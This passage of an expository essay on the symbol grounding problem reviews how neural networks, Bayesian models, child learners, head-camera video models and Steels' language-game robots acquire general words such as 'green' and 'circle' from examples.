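The controls' 63% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing between two words. Five of the ten control networks were right about every circle and square and wrong about every ellipse and rectangle, as they would be if they responded "symmetric" to everything. Learning the shape words first seems to have helped, but the paper's significance test treats the results as 2,560 separate responses. Most networks got all the images of a shape right or all of them wrong, so the test is closer to a comparison of ten networks with ten others.

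A second simulation followed Harnad's zebra example. The networks learned "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from images. They then learned "zebra" from the words "horse" and "stripes", and an invented word, "sportoise", from "turtle" and "spots". When first shown pictures of striped horses and spotted turtles, eight of the ten networks passed and none of the controls did. The reported rate of correct responses was 83%, against 7% for the controls. The 7% figure is hard to reconcile with the results for individual networks, in which six of the ten controls named at least half the zebras correctly. Those six failed because they got every sportoise wrong, so some may simply have favoured "zebra".

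### Predicates for a small world

The words pass the new-object test, at least for images much like those in training. The zebra result is more interesting because the networks had to apply a word to a new combination of features.

It is less clear what "symmetric" had come to mean. Ellipses and rectangles are also symmetric in the ordinary geometrical sense, so the researchers were using the word for something narrower. It could have meant "circle or square" or "as wide as it is tall", because both descriptions pick out the same shapes among the four the researchers used. A plus sign with arms of equal length would have separated the two meanings, since it is as wide as it is tall but is neither a circle nor a square.

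A network's words behave as predicates in both the duplicate and changed-object tests, and we can show this without an experiment. After training, a network's response depends only on its current input and its connections, so, like Kismet, it must treat an exact copy as it treats the original. If someone stretches a circle into an ellipse, the network has no record of the earlier shape and will respond as it does to any other ellipse.

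### PERC and its teachers

Taddeo and Floridi make their objection with an imagined robot called PERC, which has a camera, neural networks of the kind Harnad proposes and, at the start, no meanings. PERC is supposed to form categories such as "quadruped animal" from what it sees, and Taddeo and Floridi ask where such a category could come from. If the networks are supervised, a trainer selects the examples and corrects the responses, so the category is the trainer's. If they are unsupervised, they group the data without being given the right answers, but Taddeo and Floridi argue that the designer must still build in biases and feature detectors, and that someone outside has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

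The objection to supervision fits the shape networks well. The researchers set the number of categories at four, chose the prototypes and supplied every word. Cangelosi and colleagues admit that the statements about symmetry came as "a kind of 'Deus ex Machina'", since in a realistic world they would have to come from someone who already knew which shapes were which. They do not think learning by toil needs such a person, because the consequences of a mistake can correct the learner.

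The objection to unsupervised networks is weaker. Checking the groups tells the researchers what a network has learned, but it does not change the network. Built-in biases do affect what it learns, but any learner needs some bias to generalize beyond its examples, and a bias is not obviously a meaning. Taddeo and Floridi's own Z condition also allows an agent "educational" resources. If every correction by a teacher counts as importing a meaning, it is hard to see what those resources could be.

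### One horse for all horses

Taddeo and Floridi consider a possible solution for PERC and relate it to a dispute between the philosophers John Locke and George Berkeley. Locke held that a general word such as "horse" stands for an abstract idea, which the mind forms by collecting the features that different horses share. Berkeley replied that we have ideas only of particular things, such as one tall white horse, and that a general idea is just a particular one that we use to represent others like it. Harnad's categorical representations resemble Locke's abstract ideas. Under Berkeley's approach, PERC could use the icon of a single horse to stand for all horses, without having to extract their common features.

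Taddeo and Floridi answer that PERC would still need some way to group horses into a class and choose one horse to represent it. They also ask what, even then, would make a white horse stand for having four legs and not for being white.

The shape networks' prototypes are representatives of this kind. The largest circle is both round and large, but it stands for circles rather than large figures because the networks had to produce it for small circles too, and never for large squares. Similarly, if PERC used its white horse to represent brown horses but not white geese, the white horse would not be standing for whiteness. So what a representative stands for can depend on how the system uses it, and the system does not need to understand "horse" beforehand.

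This does not fully answer Taddeo and Floridi, because the researchers chose the circles and squares used to train the networks to ignore size. If every circle had been large and every other shape small, the training examples would have fitted both "circle" and "large", and the networks' response to a small circle would have depended on their biases.

### When is a network wrong?

Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, find a deeper problem in this dependence on the training set. Suppose a network learns "person" from examples, with perfect feedback. The examples also fit other concepts, such as "person or pattern of shadows", and only the network's responses to new cases can show which one it has learned. If it later responds "person" to some shadows at night, we would want to call this a mistake. But if its word means whatever the word correlates with, the shadows belong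 to the extension and the response is correct.

Christiansen and Chater consider two ways to defend the idea that a network can make mistakes. One is to let the meaning depend only on training, but the training examples fit both "person" and "person-or-shadow". The other is to ignore responses in poor conditions, such as darkness. But darkness is a poor condition for detecting people and a good one for detecting people-or-shadows, so we cannot say which conditions are poor until we know which concept the network has.

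After the final stage of training, one of the ten shape networks produced the word "ellipse" for only 12% of the ellipses, though it responded "asymmetric" to all of them. The researchers counted the other 88% as errors because they knew what "ellipse" was supposed to mean. Without their labels, an observer could just as reasonably say that the network had a word for a few particular kinds of ellipse.

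Christiansen and Chater also argue that the internal states of these networks are "no more 'grounded'" than ordinary symbols. Programmers usually prepare the inputs, so an observer can reinterpret them, which changes what the internal states seem to be about. For example, the pictures of shapes are grids of numbers drawn by a computer, and the same numbers could be a map of warm and cold spots. Christiansen and Chater also doubt that many categories have the fixed features Harnad is looking for, because psychologists have found that people's categories, even "bird", are graded and unstable. Harnad had already answered a version of this objection in 1990. He argued that people could not sort things as reliably as they do unless sensory categories had some invariant features, and that nobody had yet searched for those features properly.

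In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) accepts much of the criticism as it applies to networks on their own. His model uses a network only as a stand-in for whatever mechanism can learn the right features, and he calls it a mistake to assign meanings to a feature detector. In the full model, the inputs should come from real objects acting on sensors. He does not claim that grounding is the same as meaning, but he bets that a robot with the full range of human abilities would have both.

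He answers the problem of error by imagining a world that contains nothing but mushrooms, some edible and some mildly poisonous. The two kinds look alike, so at first people eat some that make them sick. They start calling these "toadstools" and gradually learn to avoid them. People in this world make a mistake whenever they eat a toadstool or go hungry beside an edible mushroom, and no observer has to decide that it is a mistake. The features they use to tell the two kinds apart may stop working in new territory, and then they will have to learn others. *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil* (Cangelosi and Harnad, 2000) used a toy world of mushrooms to simulate both learning and evolution.

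The mushroom example does give the learner a standard that doesn't depend on a teacher's vocabulary. The shape networks have no such standard, because the only consequence of responding "circle" to an ellipse is that the researchers' program corrects the network. But a simulated mushroom is poisonous only because a programmer made it so. Taddeo and Floridi raise this objection to CLARION, Ron Sun's system that learns from rewards, because its programmer sets the goals and decides what counts as success. The objection doesn't apply to a real animal. Taddeo and Floridi would have to object instead that the animal's need for food is innate, which again raises Müller's doubt about whether any agent could meet their condition.

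Taddeo and Floridi also think Harnad's reply leaves him with a dilemma. Either his strategy is too general to be of much interest, or it makes a substantial claim about how systems acquire meaning and Christiansen and Chater's objection applies in full. They have a point about generality, because a theory that accepts any mechanism able to find the right features doesn't explain how a system finds them. But that doesn't mean the system must get its categories from someone else.

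Paul Davidsson proposed keeping Harnad's link between words and perception but replacing the single categorical representation with several parts. In *A Composite Model of Concept Representation* (Davidsson, 1996), the concept of a chair includes the word "chair", an internal label, a way to recognise chairs (perhaps a three-dimensional model of a typical one), a condition for being a chair (that it could seat one person) and general knowledge, such as that chairs are often made of wood. Separating recognition from the condition could help with the problem of error, because a cardboard chair might match the model but be unable to seat anyone. Davidsson also wanted a robot to learn gradually as it met new instances, and he thought most neural networks were unsuitable for this because their structure was fixed. Taddeo and Floridi object that his learning methods still require a person to supply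 classified examples or well-chosen descriptions from which to form the categories.

### A grouping that nobody taught

Because the shape networks apply their words to new instances, the dispute about them has moved from whether a machine can learn a general word from particular examples to whose categories the words express. "Circle" and "square" fairly clearly express the researchers' categories, but "symmetric" is a more complicated case.

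After the networks had sorted the shapes, but before they had learned any words, the closest pairs in their hidden units were circles and squares (a distance of 0.82) and ellipses and rectangles (0.91). The other pairs were between 1.12 and 1.42 apart. The researchers had not trained the networks to group the shapes this way. The grouping probably arose because a large circle and a large square cover much the same part of the retina. Cangelosi and colleagues describe the category as somewhat "prepared", and think this may be why three of the control networks passed without learning the shape words. They expect naming in general to work best when it follows existing similarities.

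The researchers supplied the word "symmetric" and decided which shapes it went with, but their choice matched a grouping that had come from the images, the retina and the sorting task. A retina is a perceptual capacity, which the Z condition allows. The researchers could have tested how much the teacher contributed by also teaching a word that went against the grouping, such as one for circles and rectangles but not squares or ellipses. If the networks had learned that word just as easily, the teacher's choice would have mattered more than the similarities the networks started with.

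## How children and statistical learners get general words from a few examples

The shape networks grouped circles with squares before they had learned any words. Every learner needs some starting preference like this, because examples alone never determine what a word applies to.

In *Word and Object* (1960), the logician W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker may have meant an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at more rabbits will not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at one of its stages. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe a similar problem for a child who hears "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs by. The word could apply to all dogs, to Dalmatians,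 to Max alone, to anything spotted, or to all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse.

### Eight toys and 256 predicates

A simple count illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a learner can tell eight toys apart. For each toy, a predicate either applies or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible extensions. When the trainer calls toy 1 "green", that rules out the 128 extensions that exclude toy 1, leaving 128.

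Of those 128, 64 include toy 2 and 64 do not, and the same goes for every other toy. A learner that treats all the candidates as equally likely has no more reason to apply "green" to a green brick than to a red one. More examples do not help, because a second labelled toy cuts the candidates to 64, and each of the six remaining toys is included in half of them. The trainer can get down to a single predicate only by labelling all eight toys, and then no new toy is left to apply the word to. The count also covers only whole toys, so it leaves out Quine's rabbit parts and rabbit stages.

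To get from a few examples to a general word, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. It might group things by shape, favour simple rules, or expect a word to refer to things that look alike. Children need such a bias as much as robots do.

### Is a bias a built-in meaning?

The counting argument is a problem for Taddeo and Floridi's Z condition. They let an agent use its own capacities, but they count the biases built into neural networks as semantic resources, which the condition forbids.

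There is a good case for banning biases. If two robots see the same green ball and hear the same word, one that groups things by colour will learn a word for green things, while one that groups them by shape will learn a word for round things. Their examples are identical, so the difference in meaning comes entirely from their biases. An engineer who adjusts the bias until the robot's "green" agrees with her own has in effect loaded the word into the robot, though less directly than with a lookup table.

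One reason to allow biases under the Z condition is that a bias is not about anything. A preference for grouping by shape is neither true nor false of a frog, and it can help with thousands of words that the designer never thought of. If the condition bans every bias, the count of predicates shows that no learner, not even a child, could satisfy it by learning from examples, so failing it would be no criticism of any particular robot. The ban would lead to Müller's conclusion that nothing can meet the condition, though by a different argument. Taddeo and Floridi present the problem as open, so they presumably did not intend a condition that rules out all learning.

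The right answer seems to depend on the bias. The engineer's light meter, which responds to one band of light, has the extension of "green" built into it, but a general tendency to group similar-looking things does not. One test is whether the designers could have chosen the bias without knowing which words the robot would have to learn. If they could, it is reasonable to call the bias a capacity. If they had to know the words, they have supplied at least part of the meaning. Some cases will be borderline, but unlike a blanket ban, the test distinguishes between learners.

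### "Zav" and "a zav"

English grammar helps children tell a name ("This is Zav") from a word for a kind ("This is a zav"). Katz, Baker and Macnamara (1974) tested whether children between 15 and 28 months old notice the difference. The children saw two dolls with different hair colours. The experimenter labelled one doll, saying "This is a zav" to some children and "This is Zav" to others. Children who take the word for a kind should later pick each doll about half the time, whereas those who take it for a name should pick only the labelled doll. Hall, Lee and Belanger (2001) describe this study and its successors in *Young Children's Use of Syntactic Cues to Learn Proper Names*.

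Girls as young as 17 months chose the labelled doll significantly more often after "Zav" than after "a zav". Macnamara did not find this difference in boys, even at 28 months.

A "no" in this new-object test is ambiguous, because children who kept "Zav" for the first doll may have taken it as a predicate meaning "blonde". Liittschwager and Markman (1993) tried to rule this out with three-year-olds. They labelled a toy bear wearing a bib, moved it to a new place, took the bib off, and put an identical bear where the first one had been. The children still chose the original bear significantly more often when they had heard the word as a name. But because neither bear now had a bib, a child who thought the word meant "bear with a bib" had no correct choice and might have stayed with the first bear.

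Sorrentino's *Children and adults represent proper names as referring to unique individuals* (2001) closed this gap. In a version of her experiment that Hall and colleagues describe, she moved the bib to the second bear, so a child who had learned a word for bears with bibs should have chosen that bear. The children, whose average age was 42 months, strongly tended to pick the original. The published study combines the changed-object and duplicate tests. After learning "daxy" for a toy animal, three-year-olds and adults kept using the word for that animal, as people do with a name, even though it had moved and changed in appearance and a perfect lookalike of its earlier self stood in its old place. They did not take the word for a name when the object was a simple artefact such as a bottle.

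Hall and colleagues tested 144 toddlers in six experiments to find out how early this understanding begins. They used pairs of identical dolls and stuffed animals. The experimenter labelled one toy of a pair, moved it to a new spot and put its twin where it had been. At 20 months, it made no difference whether the label was a name or a kind word. In the first experiment, the 32 children chose only the labelled toy on 32% of the trials after a name and 30% after a kind word, and they often picked up both toys at once. By 24 months, both girls and boys chose the labelled toy significantly more often after a name than after a kind word.

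The experimenters spoke to these children in sentences, so the children could tell from the word "a" that they were hearing a word for a kind of thing. A robot may lack this cue. It would not help much with colour anyway, because "This is green" has no article, and by this cue alone "green" could as well be the toy's name. The kind of object also matters. Sorrentino's participants readily gave names to toy animals but not to bottles, so if children are any guide, a trainer should avoid using toy animals to teach "green".

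Colour words are also harder for other reasons. Xu and Tenenbaum cite evidence that two-year-olds prefer to apply a new label to things of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. In the first study of fast mapping, by Carey and Bartlett (1978), an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one" when the only other tray was olive green. Many worked out that "chromium" was a colour after one or two requests, and about half remembered the word about five weeks later. However, the adult's request had told them that chromium was not blue. According to *Young children retain fast mapped object labels*, young children remember new words for objects better than new words for shapes, colours and textures.

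Psychologists have tried to describe children's biases as constraints, for example that a new word refers to a whole object or to a kind of object. Bloom, in *The role of syntax-semantics mappings in the acquisition of nominals*, counters that children quickly learn many words that break these constraints, including pronouns, names for substances and proper names. A rule that excluded proper names would make "green" easier to learn but would prevent a child from learning "Fido", so the bias has to treat names as unlikely but still possible.

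### Why a second toy is worth more than a second showing

Probabilities can express a bias of this kind. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is a possible extension of the word. It gives each hypothesis h a prior probability p(h), which expresses how plausible that meaning was before any examples. After seeing a set of examples X, it calculates a posterior probability with Bayes' rule:

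p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) · p(h′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. The remaining term, p(X | h), is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if h is the right meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are independent random draws from the things the word applies to. If h contains all n examples, then

p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

and if h leaves out any of them, the likelihood is 0. They call this the size principle. A small extension that fits the examples gains on a large one, and gains more with every further example. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for the first four feps to be Dalmatians. If "fep" meant "Dalmatian", we would expect nothing else.

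Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learner considers only three meanings for the word applied to the green toy. "Only this toy" has size 1 and a prior of 0.01, "green things" has size 10 and a prior of 0.50, and "toys" has size 100 and a prior of 0.49. The model distinguishes meanings only by which things they cover, so "only this toy" could be either a proper name or a predicate true of one individual. After one showing, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.0049. Dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.15, 0.77 and 0.08. The probability that the word applies to a new green toy is about 0.85, the sum for "green things" and "toys", compared with about 0.08 for a new red toy, which only "toys" includes.

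| What the trainer does | Only this toy | Green things | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows one toy once | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Shows that toy three times, as one and the same example | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Draws at random three times and gets that toy each time | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| Draws three different green toys at random | 0 | over 0.99 | under 0.001 |
| Picks three different green toys without regard to the word | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

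The second and third rows differ only in how the trainer chose the toy. Suppose the word applied to ten green things and she drew one of them at random each time. The chance that the second and third draws both matched the first would be 1 in 100, so the learner would be right to suspect that the word applied only to that toy. But a trainer who keeps hold of one toy and repeats "green" has made only one draw. Xu and Tenenbaum count such repetitions as a single example, so the posteriors do not change.

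Repeating the same example therefore either leaves the probability that the word is a proper name unchanged or raises it, in the worst case to near certainty. A negative example does not lower it either. If the trainer shows a red toy and says that it is not green, the learner can rule out "toys" as the meaning, but the probability of "only this toy" rises slightly, to 0.17. Showing one different green toy with the same label rules out "only this toy".

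The last row shows how much the result depends on drawing the examples at random. If somebody chose the three green toys for a reason unconnected with the word, such as being nearest, the size principle does not apply, and every hypothesis that contains all three toys has the same likelihood. Three different toys still rule out a proper name, because a name for toy 1 does not apply to toy 2, however the toys were chosen. But they no longer distinguish "green" from "toy". The trainer would need something red to do that.

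The low prior on "only this toy" also matters. If the trainer's wording suggested a name, the learner might start with a probability of 0.10 for "only this toy" and 0.45 for each of the other meanings. One showing would then raise the probability of "only this toy" to 0.67. Something like this may happen when an English-speaking child hears "This is Zav" about a doll.

### Children, peppers and a puppet

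Xu and Tenenbaum tested the model with 45 objects from three broad classes: animals, vegetables and vehicles. In the first experiment, 22 students saw photographs of one or three examples of a new word, then picked out everything else it applied to from 24 other photographs. After seeing one Dalmatian, most of them extended the word to all the dogs, but after seeing three, they restricted it to Dalmatians. When the examples were three different breeds of dog, they chose 91% of the dogs, and when the examples were three different animals, they chose 87% of the other animals.

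In the experiments with children, the researchers used toys and a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke another language. The last experiment, with 36 three- and four-year-olds, is the most relevant to the robot and its green toy. In one condition, the experimenter held up a single toy three times and labelled it each time. In the other, she labelled three toys once each, so the children in both conditions heard the word three times. She then held up ten other toys and asked whether each one was, for example, "a fep".

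| Learners and examples | Nearly identical objects (such as other terriers) | Others of the same everyday kind (such as other dogs) | Others of the same broad class (such as other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one object | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Students, three nearly identical objects | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one object labelled three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three nearly identical objects | 94% | 6% | 0% |

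After seeing three different terriers, the children were convinced that the word was for terriers, but after seeing one terrier three times, they were undecided about how far it extended. A learner that only counted how often the word and a terrier's features occurred together would have treated the two conditions alike.

The children also did not take the repeated word for the toy's name, since they applied it to 96% of the nearly identical toys. But the experimenter always said "a fep", and by the age of three or four most children could have told from the article alone that it was not a name. The experiment is good evidence about how children choose between narrow and broad predicates, but it does not show how they would rule out a name without help from grammar.

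In a companion study, Xu and Tenenbaum changed who chose the examples. The experimenter labelled one object and then offered the child a sticker for finding two more of the same. Children pointed to near copies, and the experimenter confirmed that these had the same name. These children had now seen much the same three objects as children for whom the experimenter chose all three, but they extended the word more widely, and so did adults. The model predicts this when examples are not drawn at random from the word's extension. The result suggests that a robot that chooses its own examples should not infer much from their similarity.

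The model would be a poor solution to the symbol grounding problem, though Xu and Tenenbaum do not offer it as one. It starts with a list of possible extensions, and they assume that the learner can already tell which objects fall under each. They derived the list from the students' ratings of how similar the test objects were, so people supplied the candidate categories. Without such a list the model would not generalise well. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every subset of objects had the same prior, the size principle would always favour the subset containing just the examples. A robot with such a list would clearly violate the Z condition, because its bias would consist of meanings.

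### One child's view

The opposite approach is to give the learner no list of categories and see how much it can learn from a child's actual experience. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

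The system has one network that turns a frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. Training uses contrastive learning, which makes the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance come from the same moment and less alike when they come from different moments. The training data don't indicate which object in the frame a word refers to, or whether the object is in the frame at all. The system has to rely on "ball" coinciding with balls more often than with anything else.

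To test a word, the researchers gave the system four pictures and recorded which one it matched most closely to the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On frames from the child's own recordings, showing 22 familiar things and places, the system was right 61.6% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7%.

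One of the failures resembles Quine's problem of ambiguous reference. The system did poorly on "hand" because adults mostly talked about hands while the child was playing in sand. It associated the word with sand, and nothing in the recordings corrected the mistake.

The 61.6% score is weak evidence of how the system would do on new objects, since the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames and often showed the same crib or the same stairs. A system that had learned "crib" only as a name for this family's crib could have scored just as well. Vong and colleagues therefore also tested the system on photographs of unfamiliar objects on white backgrounds, covering 64 kinds of thing, and it scored 34.7%. It had some general words, but most were weak. It was right more than half the time on 16 of the 64 words and did better than chance on another 42.

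Even a good score on this test would leave the range of a word uncertain, because the system always has to choose one of the four pictures. If it had attached "ball" to one particular ball in the child's home, it might still choose a new ball over a sofa, a clock and a shoe because the new ball is most like the old one. A stricter test would allow it to reject all four. However, the system processes still frames one at a time, so like Kismet and the shape networks, it cannot have learned any proper names in the strict sense. Even "mama" could only be a predicate for people who look a certain way.

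### More children and better vision

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of recordings from three children, including the original one. They transcribed the speech automatically and trained a separate system for each child. The first child's system scored 57.1% on the 22 familiar concepts when trained on videos that did not overlap with the test videos, so it had not just memorised particular scenes, though the new videos still showed the same surroundings. On a larger set of 41 concepts, each tested with frames from the child's own recordings, the best scores for the three children were 51%, 49% and 43%. Vong and Lake suspect that the third child's system did worse because the parents in those recordings often talked to each other about things out of view.

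Two groups have since tried to make the learning more like a child's. The earlier systems went through the same shuffled frames up to hundreds of times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their system in a single pass through the recordings in chronological order. It came much closer to the results of ordinary training than other methods that learn from a continuous stream. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) added a bias towards whole objects. Their system outlines the candidate objects in a frame, follows them briefly around each utterance, and matches the utterance to these objects instead of to the whole picture. In Quine's example, this amounts to assuming that "gavagai" refers to the rabbit and not to its ears or the field behind it.

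The largest follow-up, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. By the paper's estimate of 4,000 waking hours a year, that is about seven months of one child's waking life. The researchers separated learning to see from learning words by giving each system an already trained vision network and leaving it unchanged while the system learned to connect images to words. Some of these networks had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, and the researchers trained others on only the children's videos.

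With the best internet-trained vision, the system chose the right photograph of a new object 81.6% of the time, across 60 kinds of object. With vision learned from the children's videos, it scored far lower, though reliably above chance, and more data did not close the gap. Even the weaker vision networks contained enough information to sort the test photographs almost perfectly. The gap appeared only when the system had to connect words with the cluttered scenes in which the children heard them.

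Most of the speech was of little use for this purpose. An automatic check classified only about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, and a comparison with human judgements suggested the true figure was about 16%. When Frank and colleagues trained their best system on only the utterances selected by the check, its score rose to 88.8%. Removing those utterances from the full set greatly reduced the score. A robot's trainer who holds up a toy while naming it provides this sort of utterance.

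They also found that systems trained on recordings from one or a few children did about as well as systems trained on the same amount of video from many children. This seems to conflict with the advice to vary the examples, but the comparison does not test learning from a single instance, because even one home contains more than one cup and more than one book, and the same cup looks different from one hour to the next. The vision network may also have done much of the generalising in advance. If it already responds to all cups in similar ways, the system will extend a word learned from a few of them to the others.

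Frank and colleagues do not regard the system as a model of how children learn. The system improves gradually from the start. One-year-olds recognise few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the system, but they improve far more steeply in their second year. The researchers suggest better memory, attention and social understanding as possible reasons. The study covers only nouns for concrete objects, so it does not show whether the same method would work for a word like "green".

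Unlike Xu and Tenenbaum's list of categories, the internet-trained vision system could have been built without knowing which words it would later be taught, and nobody attached words to its training images. By that standard, it is a capacity rather than a stock of meanings. Taddeo and Floridi could still object that people took and selected the photographs, most of which show whole, recognisable objects, so human ideas about what counts as a thing shaped the system's vision before it was taught any words. Frank and colleagues think children may inherit some of their visual abilities through evolution, in which case children do not start from nothing either.

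## Robots that agree on words for kinds of object

Kismet, iCub, the shape networks and the systems trained on children's videos all learned their words from people. Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher who worked in Brussels and Paris, worked without a teacher. His robots begin with no words or categories and have to create both by playing games with one another. Taddeo and Floridi had complained that Billard and Dautenhahn did not explain where their teacher robot's vocabulary came from, and Steels was trying to show how such a vocabulary could start.

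Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, gives a practical reason why these robots could not rely on proper names. The robots talk about coloured shapes on a whiteboard, which people keep moving, adding and removing. A robot that named individual shapes would need more and more names. It would also have to recognise each shape when it came back, which Steels considers very difficult. People don't rely on names for this either, and ask for "the small red square" rather than "O_143".

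### The guessing game

The robots play what Steels calls a language game, a scripted exchange in which a speaker and a hearer try to use a word to pick out the same thing, then adjust. The guessing game goes as follows.

1. The speaker aims its camera at part of the whiteboard, and the hearer aims its own camera at the same part. Each robot's software divides its image into segments, roughly one for each shape.
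2. The speaker chooses one shape as the topic.
3. The speaker looks for a category that applies to the topic and to nothing else in view. Steels calls this step the discrimination game.
4. The speaker says the word it links most strongly to that category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables.
5. The hearer takes the category that it links most strongly to the word, finds the shape that fits, and points by turning its camera to it.
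6. If the hearer has found the topic, the game succeeds. If not, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer looks for a category that could have been the word's meaning.

The categories come from "sensory channels", which are measurements such as a shape's horizontal position, area or greenness, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A new robot has no divisions on any channel. When it fails to find a category that separates the topic from the rest, its software picks a channel more or less at random and splits its range into two categories. After later failures, the software can split these again, so "left" may gain a subdivision for "far left". It removes categories that rarely help. Steels compares this process with natural selection and argues that the resulting categories are neither inborn nor learned from examples.

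Each link between a word and a category has a score. Steels gives a rule for changing these scores in *The role of language in learning grounded representations*. After a success, both robots raise the score of the link they used. The speaker also lowers the scores of its links from that category to other words, and the hearer lowers the scores of its links from that word to other categories. After a failure, both robots lower the score of the link they used.

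The following round uses invented words and numbers. The speaker has chosen the green square.

| Shape | Horizontal position | Greenness | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green square (topic) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Red circle | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Blue triangle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose both robots have split each channel once, at 0.5. "Left" and "high greenness" each apply only to the square, while "small" also applies to the circle. The speaker prefers the channel with the largest gap between the topic and the nearest other shape, so it chooses greenness (0.7) over position (0.5). It has two words for high greenness and says "bami", the one it links more strongly to that meaning. The hearer links "bami" more strongly to "left", so it looks for the shape on the left and points to the green square, and the game succeeds.

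In the next game somebody has moved the square to the right, and only the circle is on the left. The speaker says "bami" again, and this time the hearer points to the circle. If each change is 0.1, the scores develop like this:

| Link | At the start | After the success | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker: "bami" and high greenness | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Speaker: "tolu" and high greenness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
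| Hearer: "bami" and left | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hearer: "bami" and high greenness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first game strengthened a misunderstanding, because the hearer found the right shape for the wrong reason. Three more failures like the second would put "high greenness" ahead. If green shapes had always been on the left, the two robots could have kept their different meanings forever and still succeeded in every game. Steels points out that people do this too. A colour-blind driver who stops when the top light is lit can share the road safely with drivers who stop for red.

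### Two thousand agents

The Talking Heads experiment opened at an exhibition in Antwerp in June 1999, with other sites in Brussels and Paris. Each site had two movable cameras in front of a whiteboard. The players were programs called agents, which took turns controlling the cameras and travelled between sites over the internet. Members of the public could create agents and teach them words.

In four months the number of agents grew to just under 2,000, and they played 400,000 games. They produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but most of the words were short-lived, and eight made up about 80% of use. Four of these were for positions, such as "wogglesplat" for left, and four were for colours or lightness, such as "kazozo" for green. Over the first 200,000 games, the success rate was generally between 70% and 80%. A random guess between two shapes would succeed half the time, so this is less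 impressive than it sounds, but new agents with no vocabulary kept joining, and bad lighting sometimes made the success rate at a site collapse.

People clearly supplied some of the common words, such as "rouge" and "down", but they could not supply the meanings. The agents had taken the word "green" from a person and settled its meaning in their own games, and a few days into the experiment Steels noticed that they were apparently using it for red things. He then started teaching his own agents "rouge" instead.

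In the third game of a smaller experiment with two agents, one agent used "gofubo" for the circle on the right of a pair, and the other learned the word. Two games later they used it successfully for a blue rectangle, though neither that shape nor that colour had played a part in learning the word. Steels writes that the word was "general from the very start". Its category is half of a channel, so every shape the cameras could pick up falls inside or outside it, including shapes the agents have not yet seen. "Gofubo" therefore passes the new-object test. It also behaves as a predicate in the changed-object test, since it no longer applies to the rectangle once someone slides the rectangle to the left of its neighbour.

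The two agents' colour words are just as general, but they do not match English ones. One of them, "puxedu", meant a greenness above 0.5. In a scene from the same series, one shape scored 0.93 for greenness, 0.97 for redness and 0.26 for blueness. Most people would call that shape yellow, but "puxedu" applies to it. A trainer who wanted the robots to learn "green" would count this as a mistake, but the agents only needed the word to pick out the right shape.

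A word could keep several meanings until a scene came up in which they no longer picked out the same thing. In a group of 20 agents, "va" had three stable meanings, based on redness, blueness and vertical position, which all picked out the same shape. Around the 3,000th game, a scene appeared in which one of these distinctions no longer worked. The meaning based on position disappeared, and the one based on redness became dominant. The agents needed a suitable contrast to narrow down "va", just as Kismet needed the yellow toy to separate "green" from "bright".

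### A robot dog and three toys

None of the eight common words named a kind of object, such as a ball. In *AIBO's first words*, Steels and Kaplan returned to using a human teacher and tried to teach such words to an AIBO, a four-legged Sony robot. The AIBO had to learn the words for a red ball, a yellow puppet called Smiley and a toy imitation of itself called Poo-chi.

The teacher held up a toy, said "look" to get the robot's attention, and then either named the toy or asked what it was. The robot repeated a new word to check that it had heard correctly. When it answered a question, the teacher said "good" or corrected it.

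Steels and Kaplan did not try to make the robot separate the toy from its background, because doing this reliably requires already knowing what the toy looks like. The robot stored whole views instead. For each view, its software worked out how much red, green and blue there was in each pixel as a share of the total. It dropped the red share, which follows from the other two, and sorted the pixels into a 16-by-16 grid according to their green and blue shares. This turned every view into a list of 256 numbers. To compare a new view A with a stored view B, the robot calculated

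χ²(A, B) = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (aᵢ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two numbers for square i of the grid. A difference of 4 adds only 0.8 to the total when the numbers are 12 and 8, but it adds 4 when they are 4 and 0, so a colour that is present in one view and missing from the other counts heavily. The robot then used the word that went with the closest stored view.

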